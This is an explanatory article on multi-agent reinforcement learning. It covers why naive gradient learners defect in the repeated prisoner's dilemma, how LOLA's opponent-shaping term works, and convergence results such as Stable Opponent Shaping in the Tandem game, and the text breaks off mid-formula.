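# Learning-aware and incentive-compatible learning rules: can self-interested learners be led to better equilibria?

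## Why do self-interested learners end up with poor outcomes?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies agents, usually computer programs, that learn by trial and error while other agents do the same. The agents' interests often overlap only partly. Two self-driving cars at a junction can both get through quickly or both get stuck, and a buyer and a seller can both lose a deal that would have suited them. In such settings, agents that each pursue only their own reward often settle on an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached.

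Some researchers build learning-aware agents, which anticipate other agents' learning and act to steer it. Others look for learning rules (procedures for changing behaviour based on experience) that no agent would gain by abandoning. Both groups are trying to keep self-interested learners from ending up with poor outcomes, a failure that a few small games are enough to show.

### Policies, returns and naive learning

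The standard model is the stochastic game. At each step the environment is in some state, every agent picks an action, and the state and actions determine each agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state. The game is general-sum if the rewards need not add up to a constant, so all the agents can gain or lose together. In chess, by contrast, one side's win is the other's loss, so no result is bad for both.

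At any given moment, an agent picks actions according to its policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. The agent's return is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A γ near 1 describes a patient agent. Multiplying the return by 1 − γ turns it into an average per round.

Let θ₁ stand for the adjustable numbers that make up agent 1's policy, and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for the return it can expect when agent 2's numbers are θ₂. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change in θ₁ raises V₁ fastest. Where no formula for V₁ is available, the agent estimates this direction from sampled play, in effect by making actions more likely when high returns followed them. The simplest learning rule takes a step of size δ along the gradient, again and again:

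θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∇V₁(θ₁, θ₂), with the gradient taken in θ₁ only.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, the paper that introduced the learning-aware method LOLA, call an agent with this rule a naive learner. The naivety lies in one place. The gradient holds θ₂ fixed, although agent 2 is changing θ₂ at the same time and for the same sort of reason. ("Opponent", in this literature, means any other player and not only an enemy.)

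A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. The definition doesn't require the outcome to be good for anyone. Welfare measures how good an outcome is for the players together, by default as the sum of their payoffs. Two common alternatives, the product of the payoffs (the Nash product) and the payoff of the worst-off player, give more weight to how the players share the gains.

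### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Foerster and colleagues' payoffs, with the row player's first, are these:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 2, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium in a single round, and each player gets −2 instead of the −1 they would get from mutual cooperation.

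Repetition lets a player respond to earlier rounds. A memory-one policy depends only on what both players did in the last round, so it can be fully described by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. For a player who always defects, all five are 0. Tit-for-tat cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move, so its probabilities are 1 for the first round, 1 after the two outcomes in which the other player cooperated, and 0 after the two in which the other player defected. Because the policies have so few parameters, V₁ has an exact formula, which is a large part of why the game appeals to researchers.

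Against tit-for-tat, a player who defects gains 1 point now but loses 2 points in the next round, when the other player defects in return. A player whose γ is above ½ therefore does best by never defecting, so two such players using tit-for-tat form a Nash equilibrium in which both average −1. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, deny this because they consider the best reply to tit-for-tat to be unconditional cooperation. But unconditional cooperation earns exactly as much against tit-for-tat as tit-for-tat does, so neither player gains by switching. Their objection does hold for subgame perfection, a stricter standard that requires best replies after every possible history, including those that normal play never reaches. After one stray defection, two tit-for-tat players punish each other in alternate rounds,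 and a patient player would do better to forgive.

Tit-for-tat is one of infinitely many equilibria. According to the folk theorem of game theory, any average payoffs can arise in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if some pattern of play produces them, each player gets more than it could secure against hostile opponents, and the players are patient enough. The proof uses equilibria in which players follow an agreed pattern and punish anyone who departs from it forever after. In the dilemma, a player can always secure −2 by defecting, so there are equilibria with equal payoffs anywhere from just above −2 each to −1 each. Payoffs can also be unequal. If one player always cooperates while the other defects in every second round, the first averages −2 and the second −0.5, and patient players can sustain payoffs as close to these as they like. Always defecting also remains an equilibrium,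 however patient the players are.

### Chicken and the Coin Game

In the dilemma both players at least agree that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection. Chicken is a game in which they want different equilibria. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. With the payoffs that Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, use, both get 3 if both swerve, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 4 and leaves the other 1, and a crash gives both 0. A single round has three equilibria. In two of them one driver goes straight and the other swerves; in the last, each swerves with probability ½ and expects a payoff of 2. The welfare measures rank these outcomes differently:

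| Outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Nash product | Worst-off player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both swerve (no equilibrium in a single round) | 3, 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| One goes straight, one swerves | 4, 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Each swerves half the time | 2, 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The one-sided equilibrium has a higher total payoff than the random one but a lower payoff for the worst-off player, and both have the same Nash product. Multiplying the raw payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma would give 4 for mutual defection and 1 for mutual cooperation, which ranks defection higher, so the Nash product instead multiplies the players' gains over some fallback, such as the −2 that each can secure alone.

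Chicken also shows how a player can benefit from committing first. Suppose one driver visibly locks the steering wheel before the other decides. The second driver now gets 1 by swerving and 0 by going straight, and so swerves. Economists call this a Stackelberg outcome, in which one player, the leader, commits first and the other, the follower, best-responds. Here the leader gets 4 and the follower gets 1, but if both drivers try to lead, they crash.

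In both of these games, the players' options are defined in advance, which is rarely true of real conflicts of interest. Lerer and Peysakhovich devised the Coin Game to be somewhat closer to those conflicts. Two players, red and blue, move about a small grid on which red and blue coins appear. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The best joint plan is for each to collect only its own colour. If both grab everything, each earns 1 point per coin it takes and loses on average 1 point per coin the other takes, which comes to about zero. "Defecting" here is a pattern of behaviour over many moves, which a neural network has to learn from experience, and no exact formula for the return is available. Lerer and Peysakhovich used a 5 × 5 board and games of about 500 steps, while Lee and colleagues used a 3 × 3 board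 whose edges wrap round, with two coins at a time and games of 16 steps, so raw scores from different papers are not comparable.

### Why the gradient points to defection

Foerster and colleagues ran pairs of naive learners on the repeated dilemma 50 times, with exact gradients and a discount factor of 0.96. The naive learners finished with an average reward of −1.98 per round, almost exactly the payoff of permanent mutual defection, whereas pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The standard deviation across the naive runs was 0.14, which is consistent with a single cooperative run among the fifty. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment nine years later and again got −1.98 for the naive learners.

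The payoffs explain most of this. If an opponent cooperates with probability p after the learner cooperates and probability q after it defects, then cooperating loses the learner 1 point now but raises the chance that the opponent cooperates next round by p − q. The opponent's cooperation is worth 2 points, so the gradient points towards cooperation only if 2γ(p − q) is greater than 1. At γ = 0.96, that requires a gap between p and q of more than 0.52. The gap is 1 for tit-for-tat but usually far smaller for a policy with random starting values. If p and q were independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the gap would exceed 0.52 about one time in nine. Each learner's gradient therefore usually points towards defection from the first step. As both defect more, p and q fall towards zero and the gap narrows further, so the gradient keeps pointing towards defection.

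Nothing pushes a naive learner to reward its opponent's cooperation, either. Against a fixed opponent that rewards cooperation, the best reply is either unconditional cooperation or unconditional defection, so the learner gains nothing by making its own cooperation conditional. Reciprocity benefits a player by changing what the other player learns, and the naive gradient omits this effect.

Lerer and Peysakhovich found the same drift under conditions meant to favour cooperation. Their learners, also with memory-one policies, began each game as if both had just cooperated, and each game had only a 5% chance of ending after any round. Cooperation emerged reliably only when the temptation to defect was too low for the game to be a dilemma. They attribute this to mutual defection having a larger basin of attraction, meaning that more starting points lead to it. In the Coin Game, networks trained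 selfishly learned to grab every coin and earned about 2 points each per game, compared with 68 each for networks trained on the sum of both players' rewards.

More powerful learners can also end up with poor outcomes. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play a 100-round dilemma. The agents were built on sequence models, networks that take in the whole history of a game. Those that trained only against each other ended up in mutual defection. Such agents can represent tit-for-tat and much subtler strategies, so a lack of memory cannot explain the defection.

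The drift is only a tendency, though a strong one, and it depends on the payoffs. In *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) studied a form of the dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. Foerster and colleagues' version is the case b = 2, c = 1, with 2 points subtracted from every payoff. LaPorte and colleagues set b at ten times c, which makes cooperating profitable with even a slight tendency to reciprocate. They had both players start from the same policy and followed the undiscounted payoff gradient from 6,561 evenly spaced starting points. The gradient initially lowered all four conditional probabilities of cooperating at 3,269 of these points and raised all four at 1,424. Yet when they traced the paths to their ends, 1,835 reached full cooperation and 1,375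 full defection, while most of the others stopped at policies in between.

The outcome that self-interested learners reach also depends on their learning rule. A Q-learning agent estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state and mostly picks the best one. This is just as self-interested as following the gradient, but *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learning can reach cooperation in the repeated dilemma when it plays against a copy of itself.

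### Convergence, welfare and the choice of rule

Any learning rule raises three separate questions. Does learning converge, so that the policies stop changing? Is the end point good for the players? Would a player prefer a different learning rule, given the rules the others use?

Foerster and colleagues' naive learners never settled on stable strategies in repeated matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same learning rule does settle, but on a poor outcome.

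Training both players on the sum of their rewards does well on the first two counts, at least in the Coin Game, but fails on the third, because a player whose partner is sure to cooperate has an incentive to be selfish. When Lerer and Peysakhovich matched one of their cooperative networks with a selfish one, the selfish network earned 109 points, well above the 68 from mutual cooperation, and the cooperative one lost 56 points.

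A player facing a selfish learner can do better than to learn selfishly itself. Lerer and Peysakhovich also built a version of tit-for-tat for the Coin Game. It estimates how much its partner has gained by departing from the cooperative plan, then grabs coins for long enough to cancel that gain. A new selfish learner trained against this fixed strategy learned to cooperate, and both players earned more than two selfish learners do.

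That comparison covers only where the learner finished. A player can give up a lot of reward while teaching a partner to cooperate, so it should consider the rewards earned during learning too when it chooses a rule. Game theorists model this as a learning game, in which each player chooses a learning rule and its payoff is the reward it earns over the whole course of learning. A Nash equilibrium of this game is called a learning equilibrium.

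## How does LOLA change what another agent learns?

A naive learner gains nothing by rewarding its opponent's cooperation, because its gradient treats the opponent's policy as fixed. LOLA, the method of Foerster and colleagues, adds a term to the gradient for how the agent's policy affects the opponent's next learning step. The agent still pursues only its own reward, but it now also does so by steering what the opponent learns. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers were surprised when pairs of LOLA agents rediscovered tit-for-tat, which nobody had programmed into them.

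### From the naive gradient to the LOLA update

Let ∇₁ stand for a gradient taken in θ₁, the numbers that make up player 1's policy, and ∇₂ for one taken in θ₂. A naive learner raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its return against the opponent as the opponent plays now. A LOLA agent raises its return against the opponent as it will play after one more learning step:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

The agent assumes that the opponent is a naive learner with step size η, so the predicted step is

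Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

This step depends on θ₁ as well as θ₂, because player 1's policy affects which changes would increase the opponent's return. Player 1 can therefore influence what the opponent learns by changing its own policy.

For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion says that the new return is roughly the old return plus the step times the slope of V₁ in θ₂. Substituting the predicted step gives

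V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁ + η ∇₂V₂ · ∇₂V₁.

The product on the right is positive when the opponent's step happens to help player 1 and negative when it does harm. Player 1 now differentiates the whole expression in θ₁. Both factors of the product depend on θ₁, so the product rule yields two extra terms:

∇₁V₁ + η (∇₁∇₂V₂) ∇₂V₁ + η (∇₁∇₂V₁) ∇₂V₂

Foerster and colleagues keep the term with the mixed second derivative of V₂, the opponent's return, and drop the term with the mixed second derivative of V₁. With player 1's own step size δ, the LOLA update is therefore

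θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₁∇₂V₂) ∇₂V₁.

The last part is the shaping term, which is the product of two factors. ∇₂V₁ describes which changes in the opponent's policy would benefit player 1. ∇₁∇₂V₂ is a matrix with a row for each of player 1's parameters and a column for each of the opponent's, and each entry measures how much a change in player 1's parameter alters the opponent's incentive to change its own. Their product gives the direction in which player 1 can change its policy to increase the opponent's incentive to make changes that benefit player 1. The term is zero if the opponent's policy doesn't affect player 1's payoff, or if player 1's policy doesn't affect the opponent's incentives.

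LOLA's formula gets the timing slightly wrong by counting the effect of a policy change on the opponent one step too early. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) point out in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* that when both players update at once, the opponent cannot react to the new θ₁ until its next step.

### Anticipating a step and shaping it

The term that Foerster and colleagues drop adjusts player 1's policy to the opponent's expected update but isn't meant to influence that update. Zhang and Lesser (2010), in *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction*, had already built a learning rule on this idea alone. Each player forecasts the other's next strategy and computes its own gradient as if the other were already playing it. Zhang and Lesser proved that in two-player games with two actions each, the strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium if the forecast looks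 only a short way ahead, even if just one player forecasts and the other follows the plain gradient. For two plain gradient learners, earlier work had guaranteed only that their average payoffs converge.

Convergence to a Nash equilibrium does little good in the prisoner's dilemma, where the only equilibrium of a single round is mutual defection. In the repeated dilemma, Letcher and colleagues ran 300 training runs with a rule that only anticipates, which they call LookAhead, and its agents mostly learned to defect. Their LOLA agents, which used both the anticipation and shaping terms, mostly learned tit-for-tat. Foerster and colleagues' agents also learned tit-for-tat using only the shaping term, so shaping must produce the reciprocity.

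Hutter (2021), *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, studies a bargaining game in which a proposer divides $10 either fairly, with $5 each, or unfairly, keeping $8 and offering $2. The responder always accepts a fair split but can reject an unfair one, in which case both get nothing. A naive responder learns to accept unfair offers because $2 is better than nothing. A responder that only anticipates the proposer's next step also learns to accept them, since $2 is better than nothing whatever that step is. A LOLA responder with a large enough η can learn to reject unfair offers, at least from some starting points. Rejecting an offer costs it $2 now, but makes unfair offers less profitable, which shifts the proposer's gradient towards fair ones.

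### Two examples from the prisoner's dilemma

The payoffs are again −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and 0 and −3 when one player defects and the other cooperates. Suppose first that there is a single round, in which player 1 cooperates with probability x and player 2 with probability y. Weighting the four outcomes by their probabilities gives

V₁ = 2y − x − 2 and V₂ = 2x − y − 2.

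The slope of player 2's return in y is −1 whatever player 1 does, so the mixed second derivative is zero, which makes the shaping term zero too. The LOLA agent therefore follows the same gradient as a naive learner and ends up defecting.

Other payoffs can leave a cross term, but it doesn't lead to cooperation. If mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection 1, and a lone defector 5 against the cooperator's 0, then V₂ contains the term −xy. The shaping term pushes player 1 towards defection, because player 2 gains more from defecting when player 1 cooperates more. In any single-round dilemma, player 2 does better by defecting whatever x is, so no policy of player 1's can make player 2's gradient point towards cooperation.

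Repetition provides one. Let player 1 cooperate with probability r if player 2 cooperated in the last round, and never otherwise. At r = 1 this is tit-for-tat apart from the opening move. Let player 2 simply cooperate with probability y in every round. Player 1 then cooperates in a fraction ry of rounds, and the average payoffs per round, ignoring the opening, are

V₁ = (2 − r)y − 2 and V₂ = (2r − 1)y − 2.

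If both players start at one half, the slope of V₁ in r is −y = −0.5. A naive player 1 therefore lowers r, because returning favours reduces its payoff when y is fixed. LOLA adds a shaping term. Player 1's gain from more cooperation by player 2 is 2 − r = 1.5, and the mixed second derivative of V₂ is 2, so the shaping term is 1.5 × 2 × η = 3η. The LOLA agent's total gradient is 3η − 0.5, so it raises r if η is greater than 1/6.

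The slope of V₂ in y is 2r − 1, so when r exceeds one half, a naive partner earns more by cooperating and learns to do so. Player 1 has changed what player 2 learns without directly changing player 2's parameters or learning rule.

The anticipation term in this example is −η(2r − 1), which is zero at the starting point and negative once r is above one half. A player that merely expects more cooperation also expects to lose more by reciprocating, so it reciprocates less.

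The eventual outcome depends on η. The table shows how both players learn from r = y = 0.5 with small steps of equal size. Player 2 learns naively throughout, and player 1 uses the update without the anticipation term.

| η assumed by player 1 | Final r | Final y | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 0.15 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −1.55 | −2 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.88 | −2 |
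| 0.4 | 0.75 | 1 | −0.75 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The shaping term gives player 1 a reason to reward cooperation but not to reward it generously, so player 1 reciprocates fully only if it assumes that player 2 takes large steps. If it assumes smaller steps, it returns just enough cooperation to keep player 2 cooperating and keeps most or all of the gains. At η = 0.1, it first lowers r and raises it again only after y has fallen so far that reciprocating sacrifices little of its payoff.

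The step size η that a LOLA agent assumes for its opponent need not match the opponent's true step size. Hutter notes that whoever deploys the agent can choose η as part of their strategy. Setting η far above the true value is roughly equivalent to looking several of the opponent's steps ahead.

### Estimating the shaping term from play

When player 1 has to estimate its derivatives from sampled play, the mixed second derivative is the difficult one. Foerster and colleagues derive an estimator for it that extends the ordinary policy gradient:

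∇₁∇₂V₂ = average over games of Σₜ γᵗ · (player 2's reward at step t) · g₁(t) g₂(t)ᵀ

Here g₁(t) is the direction in θ₁ that would make all of player 1's actions up to step t more probable, and g₂(t) is the same for player 2. An entry in the table is large and positive if player 2 tended to get high rewards when both players acted in ways that increasing their respective parameters would make more likely. The entry therefore measures how player 1's parameter affects player 2's incentives. The estimator is correct on average but noisy, and Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 games for each update. Policies changed only between batches, much as a car maker might periodically retrain its fleet on the data it has gathered.

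Deriving such formulas by hand is laborious, so programmers normally write a stand-in function whose derivative equals the policy gradient and let deep learning software differentiate it. The stand-in treats sampled quantities as constants. Its first derivative is correct, but differentiating again loses terms because those quantities also depend on the policy. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018), in *DiCE*, give an example with one coin flip in which the true second derivative is −4 but the stand-in yields −2.

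To fix this, they multiply each reward by exp(τ − stop(τ)), where τ is the sum of the log-probabilities of all the actions that led up to the reward, and stop(τ) has the same value as τ but the software treats it as a constant when differentiating. The factor always equals exp(0) = 1, so it leaves the reward unchanged. Its derivative, however, is the derivative of τ times the same factor, which can then be differentiated again. They prove that this gives correct estimates, on average, for derivatives of any order.

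With this tool, a LOLA agent needs no Taylor expansion. It copies the opponent's policy, simulates games against the copy, lets the copy take a naive learning step, and repeats this for the chosen number of lookahead steps. Then it simulates games against the updated copy and differentiates its own return through the entire process. The resulting update includes both the anticipation term and the shaping term. In the repeated dilemma, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues found that this version reached cooperation with batches of 64 games, a size at which the original estimator didn't learn stably. The difference was clear, though they ran each method only five times.

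DiCE made the estimates of second derivatives correct but left them noisy. Policy-gradient methods usually subtract a baseline, such as the average return, from each sampled return to reduce noise. *Loaded DiCE* (Farquhar, Whiteson and Foerster, 2019) showed that the original DiCE could not do this for higher derivatives. The original also relied on complete sampled returns and could not use learned estimates of them. The paper's revised estimator was meant to fix both problems.

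### Modelling the opponent

The method described so far requires player 1 to know θ₂. Competitors rarely reveal their parameters, so Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA with opponent modelling. Player 1 observes the opponent's actions and estimates the parameters that make those actions most probable. It uses these estimates in place of θ₂ in the update, and keeps refitting them to recent play because the opponent keeps learning.

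LOLA can mispredict an opponent's learning step even when its model reproduces the opponent's behaviour well, because two neural networks can act identically with different parameters. In many networks, for example, doubling the weights into an internal unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. A gradient step of the same size then changes behaviour differently in the two networks, so LOLA's prediction can depend on which parameters player 1 fitted. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, demonstrated a related effect in the repeated dilemma. They gave LOLA agents the same starting policies, represented by different weights in the same kind of network, and the policies were far apart after a single update. They conclude that LOLA is ill-specified when an agent has to infer its opponent's policy, because observing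 behaviour cannot determine which parameters to use.

### What pairs of LOLA agents learned

Foerster and colleagues' 50-run comparison of LOLA pairs and naive pairs also covered repeated matching pennies, as well as agents that estimated their gradients from sampled games instead of calculating them exactly.

| Pair | Dilemma: match with tit-for-tat | Dilemma: average reward | Pennies: match with equilibrium | Pennies: standard deviation of reward |
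|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact | 20.8% | −1.98 | 0.0% | 0.37 |
| LOLA, exact | 81.0% | −1.06 | 98.8% | 0.02 |
| Naive, sampled | 20.0% | −1.98 | 13.2% | 0.19 |
| LOLA, sampled | 66.4% | −1.17 | 93.2% | 0.06 |

The tit-for-tat percentages are more likely to be shares of situations than shares of runs. Foerster and colleagues describe them as the probability that agents play tit-for-tat, but if a fifth of the naive pairs had ended in tit-for-tat, their average reward would have been about −1.8, not −1.98. A memory-one policy covers five situations, and two players who always defect both do what tit-for-tat prescribes in exactly one of them, after mutual defection, which gives 20%. On this reading, 81.0% measures how closely the learned policies resembled tit-for-tat, and the rewards are better evidence of how often the agents cooperated. Full cooperation pays −1, so an average of −1.06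 means that nearly all the exact LOLA pairs cooperated.

In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to play heads half the time. Naive learners cycle around it, because when one favours heads the other adapts, and the first then has to favour tails. If x and y are the players' probabilities of heads in a single round, and a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, then V₁ = (2x − 1)(2y − 1) and V₂ = −V₁. LOLA's shaping term for player 1 is −8η(2x − 1), which is negative when x is above one half and positive when it is below, so it pushes x back towards one half. Foerster and colleagues interpret their repeated game similarly, suggesting that a LOLA agent accounts for how exploiting an opponent's bias now would leave it open to exploitation after the opponent's next step.

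LOLA also competed in a round-robin tournament against several older learning algorithms, including two forms of Q-learning. It earned the highest average reward in the prisoner's dilemma but finished near the middle in matching pennies. An agent can also assume that its opponent uses LOLA, but this brought no gain against LOLA in the paper's tests.

The Coin Game tested whether LOLA works beyond games with five-number policies. The agents were recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from step to step, and they trained on sampled play. Over ten training runs, naive pairs picked up coins regardless of colour, so about 50% matched their own colour. The share was about 80% for LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters and about 60% for those that had to model each other, so opponent modelling kept only around a third of the improvement. The modelling agents also earned less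 reward and trained less stably.

Later work confirms the results for simple policies but casts doubt on the rest. Zhao and colleagues repeated the dilemma experiment with a range of payoffs. They counted a run as reaching tit-for-tat if the agents earned more than 80% of the best joint reward and each cooperated with probability below 0.65 after the other defected. With memory-one policies stored as five separate numbers and well-chosen settings, LOLA reached tit-for-tat in all 20 runs for every payoff that made the game a dilemma. When a neural network represented these policies, LOLA often failed to reach tit-for-tat at the payoffs that made cooperation less rewarding. With recurrent networks that received the whole history of play, LOLA agents often learned to defect always. Their LOLA agents also cooperated less in the Coin Game than the 2017 results would suggest, although differences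 in the set-up rule out a direct comparison.

### What LOLA has to know

A LOLA agent needs the opponent's current policy, either as parameters or as a fitted model. It must also know the opponent's payoffs, because V₂ appears in the shaping term, and observing the opponent's actions isn't enough to determine them. In the sampled version, the estimator uses each of player 2's individual rewards. The agent also has to know or guess that the opponent learns by following its own gradient, and how large its steps are. The DiCE version also requires a simulator in which the agent can play against predicted future versions of the opponent.

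These demands are easy to meet when one laboratory trains both agents but hard to meet between rival firms. Matrix games are an intermediate case, since the payoffs may be public even if the policies are not. On that basis, Lee and colleagues included LOLA with opponent modelling in their 2026 tournaments, giving it the opponent's actions and both players' payoffs and having it treat the opponent as a naive learner. LOLA is the oldest shaping method in the field, and this version had the second-highest score of nine methods in the repeated dilemma.

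Much of the research since 2017 has tried to relax some of these requirements. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) describes the common structure. The opponent has an internal state, a rule updates that state in response to the agent's actions, and the agent differentiates its return through the rule. In LOLA, the state is the opponent's parameters and the rule is a naive gradient step. Sane and colleagues study games with hidden roles, and they use the opponent's beliefs about the agent's role as the state and Bayes' rule as the update.

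LOLA's model of the opponent is also wrong when two LOLA agents play each other, which is the case that made LOLA known. Each agent predicts the other's next step as if the other were a naive learner. This mistake did little harm in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but Letcher and colleagues constructed a game in which two LOLA agents push each other away from every equilibrium and both end up worse off.

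## Do learning-aware updates converge, and to what?

When a single agent learns on a fixed problem, small gradient steps nearly always converge. When several agents learn at once, their policies can cycle forever, diverge, or converge to a point that suits none of them. LOLA prevents some of these failures but causes others.

### Fixed points, stability and welfare

Research on convergence usually works with losses, which players try to lower. A player's loss L is its return with the sign reversed. Let ξ stand for the players' own gradients put together, (∇₁L₁, ∇₂L₂). Naive learners with a common step size α then follow

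θ ← θ − α ξ(θ).

A fixed point is a point where ξ = 0, so naive learners that reach it stay there. Their behavior nearby depends on H, the matrix of derivatives of ξ, which describes how each player's gradient responds to a change in any player's parameters. Letcher and colleagues call a fixed point stable if uᵀHu ≥ 0 for every direction u. If naive learners start slightly away from such a point in direction u, their next step does not, to a first approximation, take them further in that direction. A strict saddle is a fixed point where H has an eigenvalue with a negative real part, and naive learners drift away from it along at least one direction.

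These definitions don't match that of a Nash equilibrium. Suppose both players have the loss xy, with player 1 choosing x and player 2 choosing y. Neither player can gain by moving away from the origin on its own, so the origin is a Nash equilibrium. It is also a strict saddle, because both losses fall without limit if one player raises its number and the other lowers its own. Conversely, if the losses are xy − x⁴ and −xy, the origin is a stable fixed point but not a Nash equilibrium, since player 1 does better at any other x. The definitions also don't take welfare into account, because they use each player's own gradient rather than the total loss.

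Even a stable fixed point may fail to attract naive learners. With losses xy and −xy, the origin is stable and is the only Nash equilibrium, but each naive step is at right angles to the line back to the origin. With step size α, the squared distance from the origin grows by a factor of 1 + α² at every step, so the players spiral outwards. If both players instead use LookAhead, each anticipating the other's step without trying to shape it, the factor becomes 1 − α² + α⁴. This is below 1 for any α below 1, so the players converge to the origin.

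### How LOLA goes wrong in Tandem

The game in which Letcher and colleagues showed that two LOLA agents can harm each other is called Tandem. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and pedal with forces x and y. They need x + y to be close to zero to move together, but each finds it easier to pedal forwards. Their losses are

L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y.

Both players' gradients equal 2(x + y − 1), so naive learners converge to points where x + y = 1. Every such point is a stable fixed point and a Nash equilibrium. Players who start with x = y end at x = y = ½, with a loss of 0 each. The total loss is lowest at x + y = ½, where players with x = y would have a loss of −¼ each, so naive learners already pedal too hard.

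LOLA agents pedal even harder. When player 1 raises x, player 2's gradient changes so that a naive player 2 would ease off, which would benefit player 1. The shaping term therefore pushes x upwards even at x + y = 1. Against a naive partner at α = 0.1, x + y settles at 1.125 while x keeps rising and y keeps falling, so player 1's loss falls without limit and player 2's grows. But when both players use LOLA, both pedal harder and neither eases off. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant.

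The resting point depends on which version of LOLA the players use. Foerster and colleagues' original update has only the shaping term and rests at x + y = 1/(1 − 2α). Letcher and colleagues' version also includes the anticipation term and rests at x + y = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α). The table gives the results for level players at α = 0.1.

| Outcome | x + y | Loss for each player |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest total loss | 0.5 | −0.25 |
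| Naive or LookAhead pair | 1 | 0 |
| LOLA pair, shaping term only | 1.25 | 0.3125 |
| LOLA pair, both terms | 1.33 | 0.444 |

Every update moves x and y by the same amount, so the gap between them never changes, and each LOLA agent ends up worse off than its naive counterpart by 0.3125 or 0.444 wherever the pair starts. Smaller steps reduce this loss but slow learning. With larger steps, the version with both terms stops converging, and x + y diverges to infinity once α reaches ¼.

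### Stable Opponent Shaping

LookAhead leaves the fixed points of naive learning where they are, because its update is ξ multiplied by a matrix and so vanishes wherever ξ does. But without shaping it mostly defects in the repeated dilemma, so Letcher and colleagues' remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), uses as much of LOLA's shaping term as it can without losing LookAhead's stability. Write ξ₀ for the LookAhead gradient and χ for the shaping term. The update is

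θ ← θ − α(ξ₀ − pαχ),

which is LookAhead at p = 0 and LOLA at p = 1. At every step SOS computes two upper limits on p and uses the smaller.

SOS limits p in two ways. First, if the shaping term pulls against the LookAhead gradient, SOS shrinks p until shaping cancels at most a fixed fraction of that gradient. The combined update can then be zero only where the LookAhead gradient is zero, which rules out resting points like LOLA's in Tandem. Second, once the length of ξ drops below a threshold b, SOS sets p to the square of that length, so shaping fades out near fixed points.

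Letcher and colleagues' main theorem applies to games whose losses have three continuous derivatives. It shows that SOS converges to a stable fixed point where H is invertible, if it starts close enough and α is small enough. The proof depends only on the update's first-order behaviour near the point. Since p shrinks with the square of ξ, shaping has no first-order effect there, so their convergence result for LookAhead also holds for SOS. They also prove that SOS with small steps can converge only to fixed points, and that with random starting values it almost surely avoids nearby strict saddles.

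These results are all local, and how close the starting point and how small α must be depend on the game. Every player also has to run SOS with exact derivatives and access to the others' parameters. Tandem falls outside the theorem because its fixed points form a line and H is not invertible on it. SOS still did well there, with an average loss of 0 over 300 runs at α = 0.1, compared with 4/9 for LOLA.

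The theorem also does little to predict which outcome players reach when there are several. It applies equally to good and bad stable fixed points, and even to the one above that isn't a Nash equilibrium. In the repeated dilemma, SOS mostly learned tit-for-tat, much as LOLA did, but the theorem doesn't explain this result. Letcher and colleagues set b low, at 0.1, so that shaping would stay active long enough to move the agents past poor fixed points. Also, programs commonly store cooperation probabilities as log-odds, which puts both tit-for-tat and permanent defection at infinite parameter values, where a theorem about ordinary fixed points doesn't apply.

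### Would consistent beliefs about each other help?

LOLA's error in Tandem looks like a mistaken belief, since each agent expects its partner to give way like a naive learner when the partner is also using LOLA. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) tested whether this inconsistency is why LOLA abandons stable fixed points, as Letcher and others had suspected, and found that it is not.

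The obvious correction is to assume a more sophisticated opponent. Second-order LOLA assumes that the opponent uses ordinary LOLA, third-order LOLA assumes a second-order opponent, and so on. If h₁ⁿ and h₂ⁿ are the players' updates at order n, the next order is

h₁ⁿ⁺¹ = −α ∇₁L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + h₂ⁿ),

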